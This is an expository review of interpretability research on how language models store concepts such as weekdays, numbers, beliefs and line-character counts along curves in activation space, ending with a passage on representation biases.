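In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need several dimensions. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and applied PCA to the results. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century each had a group in which they lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

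The researchers call a feature irreducible if it can't be split into parts that are independent, as latitude and longitude may be, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds. The coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent. On a circle of radius 1, for example, if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0. The three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a score that combined both criteria.

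Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would get, so a model can have these circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. The circle therefore carries enough information for later layers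 to identify the day, but the experiment doesn't show how they compute the answer.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related shape for the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number a as a linear function of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

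The first term places the numbers along a line, and each of the four periods T adds a circle. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle with period 10, so a number's angle on that circle gives its last digit. An ordinary helix combines a line with one circle, so this shape, with four circles, is called a generalised helix.

Circles suit addition because adding a number corresponds to a rotation. On a circle with period 10, the number 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12.

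Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the fit by patching. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix's prediction for *a*, and measured the increase in the logit of the correct answer for *a*. The table gives the largest increase at any layer of GPT-J. The principal components and the polynomial have as many terms as the helix.

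| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix did best on addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But the principal components did better on the last three tasks, which suggests that the activations also hold information about numbers that the helix misses.

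### Why a straight push leaves the circle

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, an angle of 3 × 360°/7, or 154.3°. The midpoint of the straight line between two points an angle φ apart is cos(φ/2) from the centre, which here is cos(77.1°) = 0.22. An activation halfway along the line has therefore lost most of what marks it as a weekday. The midpoint is 0.62 from the centre for days two steps apart and 0.90 for neighbours, so steering along a straight line does less harm over short distances.

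Steering along the arc avoids this. If u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the circle's plane and c is its centre, the points on the circle are

p(θ) = c + cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂.

Increasing θ from 0° to 154.3° moves the activation from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday, always at the full radius.

A steering vector also does not transfer from one day to another. With Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43), the difference is (−1.90, 0.43). Adding this vector to Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is far outside the circle and closest to Thursday, although three days after Tuesday is Friday. No fixed vector works for every starting day, but a rotation by 154.3° does. Because a rotation about the origin is a linear map, a single matrix in the model could perform it.

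### Where do the curves come from?

Circles can arise from counts of how often words appear together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) reports that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The paper proves that this symmetry produces circles in the word vectors that methods such as word2vec learn from these counts alone.

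The four seasons make a small example. Suppose each season has an association of 3 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table of associations is

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Two of the matrix's eigenvectors are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 3. If we use their entries as coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie in order on a circle. The eigenvector (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 and adds a smaller up-and-down variation between successive seasons in a third dimension. The remaining eigenvector has the same entry for every season, so PCA removes it when subtracting the mean.

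The same thing happens when the cycle has more words. The eigenvectors are waves around the cycle, and the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The first two principal components therefore show a circle, and later ones add ripples. Historical years do not form a cycle, so the theory predicts an open curve with ripples for them. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a language model.

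The circle of months survived even when every co-occurrence of two months was deleted from the Wikipedia counts. The months' links to the many other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to restore the order, but their links to non-seasonal words, such as "one" to "seventeen", were not. This explains how GPT-2 could have a circle of months that it can't use for calculation, although the proofs apply to simple word vectors and not to transformers.

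The theory also shows that a linear probe can recover the year from an open curve by adding up the curve's waves, and that the probe is more accurate when it uses more of them. So a successful linear probe for a quantity does not show that the model stores that quantity along a straight line.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, asked what distances along such a curve mean. They assume that the cosine similarity of two nearby feature vectors depends only on the distance d between the concept values, as g(d²). For unit vectors u and v, the squared distance is

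‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) ≈ −2g′(0) d²,

because g(0) = 1. Every short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times the corresponding step between concept values, and adding up the steps gives the same ratio for the whole curve. If the cosine falls as 1 − d²/200, for instance, one unit of the concept takes up 0.1 units of the curve. The straight-line distance between two far-apart points has no such simple meaning, since the curve may bend back towards itself.

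The researchers tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 Small. The years fell in nearly perfect order along the curve, but recent years were farther apart. Distances along the curve matched differences in log(2019 − year) much better than differences in the years themselves, with a correlation of 0.99. On this logarithmic scale, the nine years from 1990 to 1999 take up almost five times as much of the curve as those from 1900 to 1909. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, which partly justifies the choice of year, but the researchers adopted the logarithm only after even spacing had failed. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, ordinary calendar distance gave a correlation of 0.97.

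Modell and colleagues also suggest that bends help a model by letting later layers read more functions of the concept with a single dot product. If a model stores the numbers 1, 2 and 3 on a straight line, no dot product can be highest for 2. If it stores each number z as (z, z²), the dot products with (4, −1) are 3, 4 and 3.

### Can a model store a belief as a point?

A prediction often depends on something the text doesn't state, such as the hidden state of the process that generates the text. An ideal predictor assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates these probabilities after every token. If there are three hidden states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state.

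*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats three steps, outputting 0, then 1, then a random bit. At first, an observer gives each step a 1/3 probability of coming next. After seeing a 1, the observer knows that either the 1 step or the random step produced it. The 1 step is twice as likely to have done so, so the random step comes next with probability 2/3 and the 0 step with probability 1/3. If the next bit is 0, the step after it is equally likely to be the 0 step or the 1 step.

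The observer now expects 0 or 1 with equal probability, as at the start, but the two beliefs give different predictions for later digits. If the next digit is 0, the observer can now be sure that a 1 will follow, whereas under the initial belief a 1 would follow with probability 2/3. A model trained only to predict the next token could discard this difference at the current position, although later predictions depend on it.

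Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on processes for which they could calculate the ideal beliefs about the hidden state. In one process with three hidden states, these beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle of possible beliefs. A linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream recovered this fractal, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre, so the linear map did not create the pattern.

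For that process, differences in next-token probabilities could explain the shape almost as well. The second experiment is more informative because it uses a process with 36 beliefs, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The final layer alone did not contain the full pattern, but the activations of all layers together did. These regressions do not show that the model uses the beliefs.

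Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, looked for something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, a model trained on ordinary text. Their prompts were lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's next-number probabilities resembled that distribution. Varying the mean from 300 to 700 at a fixed spread of 100 traced one curve in activation space, and varying the spread from 20 to 200 at a fixed mean of 500 traced another. The researchers call these activations posteriors, or beliefs about the mean and the spread. Strictly, though, the model outputs a predicted distribution for the next number, which can be wide even when there is no uncertainty about the mean.

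When the mean switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly. The predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value.

Sarfati and colleagues also steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Adding a multiple of the difference between the average activations for these two means moved the output to a mean of 500, but made the distribution far too wide. Steering along a curve through the activations for intermediate means kept the spread much closer to 100.

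Mixing two vectors just before W_U gives the geometric mean of their output distributions. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, their geometric mean is also normal with that spread, and the final RMSNorm could only make it narrower. So the widening suggests that the model's outputs were not exactly normal, perhaps because numbers far from the mean were too likely. Steering along the curve works better here, but how much steering damages the output depends on the distributions as well as the shape of the path.

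### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A fitted curve includes points between its data points, whether or not the model uses them. Engels and colleagues found that describing a time as "very early" or "very late" on a given day shifts Mistral's activation slightly towards the previous or next day, respectively, which suggests that the circle formed by the days of the week represents continuous time.

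Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether points between weekdays on the circle represent times of day, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the weekday halfway to its neighbour. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a time-of-day direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, which shows that the model does represent the time of day, but in a different direction.

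The points between days could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. The researchers varied this uncertainty with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the two days became equally likely, activations moved 21–27% closer to the centre but stayed at nearly the same angle as one of the two days. This fits neither an arc between the days nor the straight line that a weighted average of two beliefs would follow, so the triangle of beliefs in small transformers may not be a good guide to how a language model represents uncertainty between two weekdays.

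Steering in an early layer also had uneven effects, with later activations and the output barely changing near each weekday but changing quickly between weekdays. Wurgaft and colleagues earlier reported smooth changes when steering along the same kind of curve, but they intervened close to the output, where few layers remained to sharpen the differences. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of the step pattern comes from the weekday tokens' own logits, though a weaker version remained after the researchers excluded them. Weekdays are discrete in language, so the result may not apply to colours or temperatures.

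### Finding curves among many features

A sparse autoencoder can rebuild a curved feature, but not necessarily in a readable way. Its activations can't be negative, and nonnegative combinations of two vectors cover only a wedge of a plane, so it needs at least three dictionary vectors to rebuild a circle centred on the origin. A sparsity penalty encourages it to use more vectors, with few active at each point on the circle.

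In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a curve. It can capture the curve with a small group of vectors that span its subspace and are active together, shatter it into separate regions with one vector each, or dilute it across many vectors that cover overlapping regions. The researchers trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. When the concept was calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and were active every ten years, others indicated the decade, and no single feature showed the curve.

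If a concept is a curve, that could help explain why SAEs trained from different starting points learn different features, since there are many equally good ways to divide up a curve. It could also explain why steering with a single feature sometimes fails, because moving along one local direction soon leaves the curve.

To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was on (s_i = 1) or off (s_i = −1), and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

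p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i).

Here h_i accounts for how often feature i is active, and J_ij measures its direct link to feature j, which is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. Features with a negative link can also belong to the same curve, because features for different parts of a curve are rarely active together. Grouping strongly linked features recovered known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Grouping by the directions of dictionary vectors, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed in a comparison on three known shapes, but that comparison used only nine features. Bhalla and colleagues describe their method as a workaround until better tools exist.

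If researchers already know the concept's values, they can look for the curve directly. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced the Manifold Probe. An ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed target, such as a song's release year z, from the activation x. The Manifold Probe also learns which function f of the year is easiest to predict, by minimising

Σ_i (f(z_i) − w · x_i − b)²

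plus penalties for large weights and for a wiggly f. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise f = 0 would give a perfect score. The method then finds a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Regressing the activations on each function f_k gives a vector u_k, and the curve is u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …. As in the two-concept example earlier, the vectors w that read the feature differ from the vectors u_k that write it.

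Modell applied the probe to 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the United States, using activations from Llama 2 7B. Linear probes could approximately separate decades and many states, and could predict some functions of the year more accurately than the year itself. Steering along the time curve changed the release years the model gave, which is evidence that the model uses the curve.

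*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., November 2026) presents a method that needs no labels. It starts from the fact that a feature stored along a direction can become stronger or weaker without leaving that direction. The activation therefore lies in its own tangent space, the set of directions in which it can move while staying among realistic activations. On a circle centered at the origin, the activation is instead perpendicular to the tangent.

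Suppose h = (cos θ, sin θ, a), where the first two coordinates form a circle and a is the strength of an ordinary linear feature. The tangent directions are (−sin θ, cos θ, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Projecting h onto them gives (0, 0, a), so the linear feature remains and the circle disappears.

Mackey and colleagues tested this on a small network that added numbers modulo 53 and copied eight sparse inputs. With only the tangent part of its activations, the network copied well but added no better than chance. With only the perpendicular part, the reverse was true. In three open language models, the tangent part held most of the content the J-lens could read, except in tasks with known curved features.

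However, the test can misclassify a curved concept as linear. Engels and colleagues observed that the circles in their SAE reconstructions vary in radius with the feature's intensity, so the overall shape is closer to a cone. A cone contains the whole ray from its tip through each of its points, so every activation on it lies in its own tangent space. If intensity varies in the data, the test would therefore count the weekday circle as linear.

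### Do circles refute linearity?

Whether a cone counts as linear depends on the definition. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah replied to the debate over circles in 2024 that a feature can have several dimensions and still be linear, as long as features add together and become stronger by scaling. Modell and colleagues write this version as

h = Σ_f ρ_f v_f,

where ρ_f is the strength of feature f, and v_f is a unit vector that can point anywhere within the feature's own subspace. For weekdays, v_f gives the position on the circle and ρ_f the radius. The original hypothesis is the special case in which v_f never changes.

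Circles refute the strong hypothesis that every feature has one dimension, but not the broader claim that activations are sums of sparse features. Engels and colleagues challenge only the first claim.

Experiments by Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence that the model adds a vector from the preceding text to the weekday's position on the circle. In 32,799 web excerpts that ended in a weekday, activations for the same day were widely scattered, typically 0.65 circle radii from their average. The researchers then swapped in the other six weekdays and subtracted the average activation of each excerpt's seven versions from each version. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, so the preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days by the same vector, as expected if the two are added.

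Some representations do not fit the sum as easily. Lee and colleagues cite a recurrent network that stores token positions in concentric layers, so a vector's length encodes a position instead of a feature's strength. That network is not a transformer, but it shows that the broader hypothesis could fail too.

The broader version also needs a limit on dimensions, because any shape fits into a large enough subspace. In the seasons example, the circle stood out because its eigenvalue was 3 and the ripple's was 1. If different seasons had no association, every eigenvalue would be 3, and each season would have its own perpendicular direction. A circle and a set of separate directions are two ends of a scale, and a circle with strong ripples lies between them. For weekdays, it may be more useful to ask how much of the variation lies in the circle's plane, and whether later layers use the rest,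 than to ask whether the feature is linear.

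## How does a model use such curves to break a line of text?

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text has to recognise when a line is full. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, from the token embeddings to the predicted line break. The model stores values on curves and also computes with them.

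### The task

The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word still fits, because the input gives neither the length of a token nor the width of the line. In the study's main example, a passage is wrapped at 50 characters and its last line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum.", which takes up ten characters with the space before it. Only eight are left, so a line break is correct, and Haiku gives it a probability of 0.79.

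For a larger dataset, the researchers removed all line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within a chosen width. The widths ranged from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. At each width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line. The researchers varied the width because at any single width the characters used and the characters left always add up to the same number, so a probe can't distinguish which of the two the model represents.

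### Counting with attention

The token embeddings carry information about length, and attention heads in the first two layers turn it into a running count. This is difficult because a head's attention weights sum to 1, so it computes an average, and the average token length in a line doesn't grow as the line does.

The paper gives a toy solution. The head assigns the same small weight α to each token since the last line break and the rest of its weight to the line break itself, which contributes nothing to the output. If the tokens have lengths ℓ₁, …, ℓ_n, the output is

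α(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_n),

which is proportional to the number of characters. With α = 0.05, ten tokens of four characters each give 0.05 × 40 = 2. After 1/α = 20 tokens the line break has no weight left to give up, so longer lines need more heads.

Haiku's heads work more roughly. One of them attends to the line break for about the first four tokens and pushes the estimated character count towards 5–20. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens and pushes the estimate towards 40, or lower if those tokens are short and higher if they are long. Other heads switch at other points in the line. Together, five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reached 0.97. The researchers left out the MLP blocks, which affected the count only about a quarter as much as attention did.

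### Why an accurate linear probe doesn't imply a line

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. As with historical years, a linear probe can predict this well even when the model stores the values along a curve. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve. Six components captured 95% of their variance, and in the first three the curve resembled a helix.

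A simple helix shows how both results can be true. Suppose the model stores the count n as

(cos(2πn/150), sin(2πn/150), n/150).

A probe that reads only the third coordinate recovers n perfectly, with an R² of 1. But that coordinate has a variance of about 0.083, while the variances of the other two add up to 1, so the probe's direction accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the vectors. R² measures how well the count can be recovered from the activation, so a high R² doesn't imply that the probe's direction captures most of the activation's variation.

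Errors can also be large enough to matter for this task even when R² is high. If the counts are evenly spread from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 corresponds to a typical error of about five characters, the length of a short word. Probes trained to choose among the 150 counts also had a typical error of five characters.

### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be a poor way to store 150 counts. If neighbouring counts are far enough apart to stand out from noise, the vectors for high counts must be very long, and RMSNorm then discards their length. After normalisation, a line covers at most half a circle. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep the counts distinct but take up 150 dimensions. It would also make 42 no more similar to 43 than to 130, so a slightly wrong estimate would give an unrelated vector.

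What the model needs is a set of vectors that are similar for nearby counts and unrelated for distant ones. Gurnee and colleagues worked out what happens to such a pattern when it has to fit into a few dimensions, using counts arranged in a closed loop to keep the mathematics simple. As in the example of the seasons, the eigenvectors of the table of similarities are waves, and the best compression keeps the strongest ones. Take five dimensions, made up of a constant and the two slowest waves, all weighted equally. The similarity between two counts an angle φ apart on the loop is then

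s(φ) = (1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ) / 5.

This similarity falls from 1 at φ = 0 to 0 at 72° and −0.25 at about 104°, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the loop. The researchers call the rebound "ringing" and found it in the similarities between Haiku's count vectors. Ringing makes the vectors for some distant counts slightly similar, but neighbours are √2 times as far apart as they would be on a plain circle with vectors of the same length. Close counts are therefore easier to distinguish without longer vectors or many more dimensions.

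The paper's claim that rippled curves are optimal holds only for the pattern of similarities that the researchers chose and for a least-squares measure of error. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours along the curve and repelled the rest, and ripples appeared again. So we should expect ripples when many ordered values share a few dimensions. It is less clear that Haiku's curve is the best one for breaking lines.

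### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers removed the curve's leading components from the residual stream in an early layer. The loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break.

They then changed the count itself in the "aluminum" passage. With μ_c for the average activation at count c, the change was

h ← h − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They made this swap in three neighbouring early layers at the last two tokens, keeping the earlier token's count six characters below the later one's, as in the original text. At a count of only 40 characters, "aluminum." would just fit. Replacing only the part of the activation in the six-dimensional subspace changed whether Haiku broke the line. This is better evidence than the ablation because it gives the model a different count instead of removing the count.

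### Rotating one curve against another

The model represents the width of earlier lines on a second curve, which it stores at the line-break tokens. To compute how much room is left, an attention head has to compare the current count with this width. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for each quantity and compared their directions. In the residual stream, each count's probe was most similar to the probe for the same width, but their cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. They then passed the count probes through the query matrix of what they call a boundary head, and the width probes through its key matrix. The highest cosine similarities rose to almost 1 and now occurred where the count was slightly lower than the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

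A circle is enough to show why this works. Let the query for count i be (cos iω, sin iω) and the key for width k be (cos kω, sin kω), where ω is the angle between neighbouring values. If the QK matrix also rotates one circle against the other by an angle εω, the attention score is

cos((k − i − ε)ω).

The score is highest when exactly ε characters are left, whatever the line width. With ε = 5, the head attends most strongly to the previous line break when the text reaches character 45 of a 50-character line or character 75 of an 80-character line. This comparison requires at least two dimensions because, as with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 earlier, a dot product can't peak partway along a straight line.

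One head is not enough, however, because its response falls off on both sides of the peak. The first of the three heads examined in the paper gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20 characters, and the third's between 5 and 15, so the sum of the heads' outputs can separate values that a single head cannot distinguish. The sum traces an evenly spaced curve, and two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in the model's representation of the characters left. Removing these two dimensions again mainly affected line-break prediction.

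The ripples also produce weak matches between the wrong counts and widths. The softmax in the attention head suppresses most of these matches, because it turns small differences between scores into large differences between weights.

### Does the next word fit?

About 90% of the way through the model, the average vectors for the number of characters left on the line and for the length of the next token lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Both curves are only moderately bent here, perhaps because they cover a smaller range. If we treat them as straight, with i characters left along one axis and a next token of length j along the other, the token fits when i ≥ j, so a flat boundary can separate "break" from "continue". The "aluminum" example lies at (8, 10), on the "break" side.

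If the model stored both lengths along the same direction, the residual stream would hold only their sum, and (8, 10) would look the same as (10, 8). Perpendicular subspaces prevent this and let later layers read each length separately. They are not strictly necessary for comparing the lengths, because a model could also store the two in opposite directions and read their difference from a single number.

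A separating plane taken from the average vectors predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91. Some errors come from using only three dimensions, and others occur when Haiku expected a different word. The plane can't be the whole mechanism, since many words consist of several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also compared Haiku's predictions with those for the same text without line breaks. They found no sign that the model takes probability away from every word that is too long and gives it to the line break.

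### Visual illusions

The researchers looked for text that would disrupt the count by examining what the counting heads do elsewhere. Some of these heads attend to "@@", a string that marks positions in git diffs (records of changes to source code), where a model may need to restart its count. The researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" passage without changing the length of its lines. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and Haiku no longer predicted the new line correctly.

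To check whether any odd string would have the same effect, they tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, but a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, such as ">>". Sequences that drew more attention away from the line breaks also tended to lower the probability more.

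The "@@" result is convincing because the heads' behaviour elsewhere suggested the string in advance. The wider comparison is weaker evidence, since code symbols could also make a line break less likely for reasons unrelated to counting. Changing the heads' attention without changing the text would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Two descriptions of the same computation

Gurnee and colleagues found the curves without looking for them. They began with probes and patches and made little progress, partly because they were probing for a mixture of token position and line width, which the model does not represent cleanly. They made their breakthrough using a crosscoder with a dictionary of 10 million features. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. They then used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on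 a single prompt, to identify the features that mattered.

Ten of these features tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. Two or three were usually active at a time, and their relative strengths gave the position between them. Together, the ten features reproduced the whole curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's own vector. The two accounts correspond as follows:

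| Part of the mechanism | In terms of features | In terms of geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Current count | Which features are active, and how strongly | Position along the curve |
| Comparison with the width | Many weights linking pairs of features through a head | Rotation of one curve against the other |
| Similarity between distant counts | Interference between overlapping features | Ripples in the curve |

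Both accounts can be accurate, but the geometric one is shorter. If ten features represented the count and ten the width, a full description of one head would include up to 100 interactions, whereas describing it as a rotation requires only an offset. The researchers use the term "complexity tax" for the extra description needed when an explanation is true but misses a simpler structure.

In Haiku, the features matched the curve unusually neatly. Dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve in much the same way, although some features also depended on the line width. A researcher starting from the diluted features that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B might not have recognised the curve.

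The task was also unusually easy to study because the count is a known, continuous quantity that a program can label in any amount of text. Even so, finding the geometry took researchers a great deal of time, and the paper presents the result as proof that such structure exists, not as a general method. Several steps remain unexplained, including how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it handles uncertainty about the count, and what it does when likely next words differ in length.

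### Do open models have the same curves?

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in several families of open models. The study used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe for the count at every layer.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe R² | Best layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
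| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 (accuracy for all sizes) | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

The smaller of the two Pythia models has the slightly better probe but predicts far fewer line breaks, so a readable character count is not enough to predict them well. Even the largest GPT-2 model does much worse than Pythia 410M, so size isn't decisive either, and T-Tech suggests that training data matters more. However, because every line had the same width, these probes could be measuring the characters left in the line instead of the characters used.

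In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) looked for the comparison step in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to write sentences with a set number of words and found three attention heads in layer 18 whose combined output was strongest just before the target length. In prompts that repeated random strings of equal length, the heads' queries lay along one curve, arranged by position, and their keys lay along another, arranged by the length of the earlier strings. For two of the heads, queries and keys were most similar when position and length were about equal, and the similarities showed the same ringing as in Haiku.

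The researchers also patched in activations from the ends of shorter strings. The model then predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length, so these tokens do carry the target length. The evidence that the curves align is only observational. The similarity in geometry is still notable because the model and task are different, although two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study and knew what to look for.

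*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested the count curve causally in Llama 3.1 8B. The curve's first three principal components at layer 5 accounted for 96.8% of the variance of the average vectors. At a width of 150, removing these components increased the average error in line-break position from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

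They also tried to improve the model by training a LoRA on its first six layers to bring the activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it to predict line breaks. The average error across all widths and context lengths fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training on the task. But training the same layers to represent the count along a single direction reduced the error to 7.9, so most of the gain did not depend on the helix.

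Copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Todd and colleagues conclude that the training had useful effects outside the helix. They had to copy 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 5 to recover 68% of the improvement. But the failed helix copy is weak evidence against the curve. They copied only the three directions that their probes read, and removing those directions, unlike removing the principal components, had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. As in the two-concept example, the model may write the count along other directions.

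## Does the shape of activations show what the model computes?

In the line-breaking studies, changing the count changed where Haiku broke the line, which showed that the curves mattered. Many geometric findings rest on weaker evidence, such as a PCA plot or an accurate probe. These measurements can be correct and still mislead, because the structure that stands out in the activations may have little to do with what the model computes.

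### Two tasks, one tenth of the variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on tasks where the correct computation is known. One network received 32 bits and had separate outputs for two independent features. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned to output both correctly on new inputs.

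In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then used each feature's value to predict the activations of the layer just before the outputs. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one about 5%. The last step is the same for both features, a single linear readout, so their role in the output doesn't explain the gap.

A PCA plot of this layer shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign of the hard feature. When the researchers kept only the first two principal components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its answers for the hard feature were no better than guessing. Its answers for the hard feature improved only when they kept at least four components.

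The hard feature's direction affects the network's answer even though it accounts for little of the variance. For each feature, adding or subtracting the difference between the average activations for its two values flipped the network's answer for that feature on every test input and left the other answer unchanged. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as expected if the activations for its two values lie closer together.

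Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature first, and training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The rest arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in many ways. To check whether exactly one of two bits is 1, for example, it can compute "at least one" and subtract "both", which gives 01 and 10 the same activations. It can also use one neuron for 01 and another for 10, which gives 00 and 11 the same activations. Either way, much of the variance comes from these intermediate steps and not from the final answer. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and counted the variance due to every pattern of that feature's four bits, the gap disappeared.

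No simple correction would remove the bias, because it depends on the architecture and the data. Rare features explained less variance than common ones. In transformers trained on letter sequences, simpler features again explained more variance just before the output, and so did features the model had to output earlier. But in some image networks with residual connections, shape explained more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

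### Why similar activations can hide different computations

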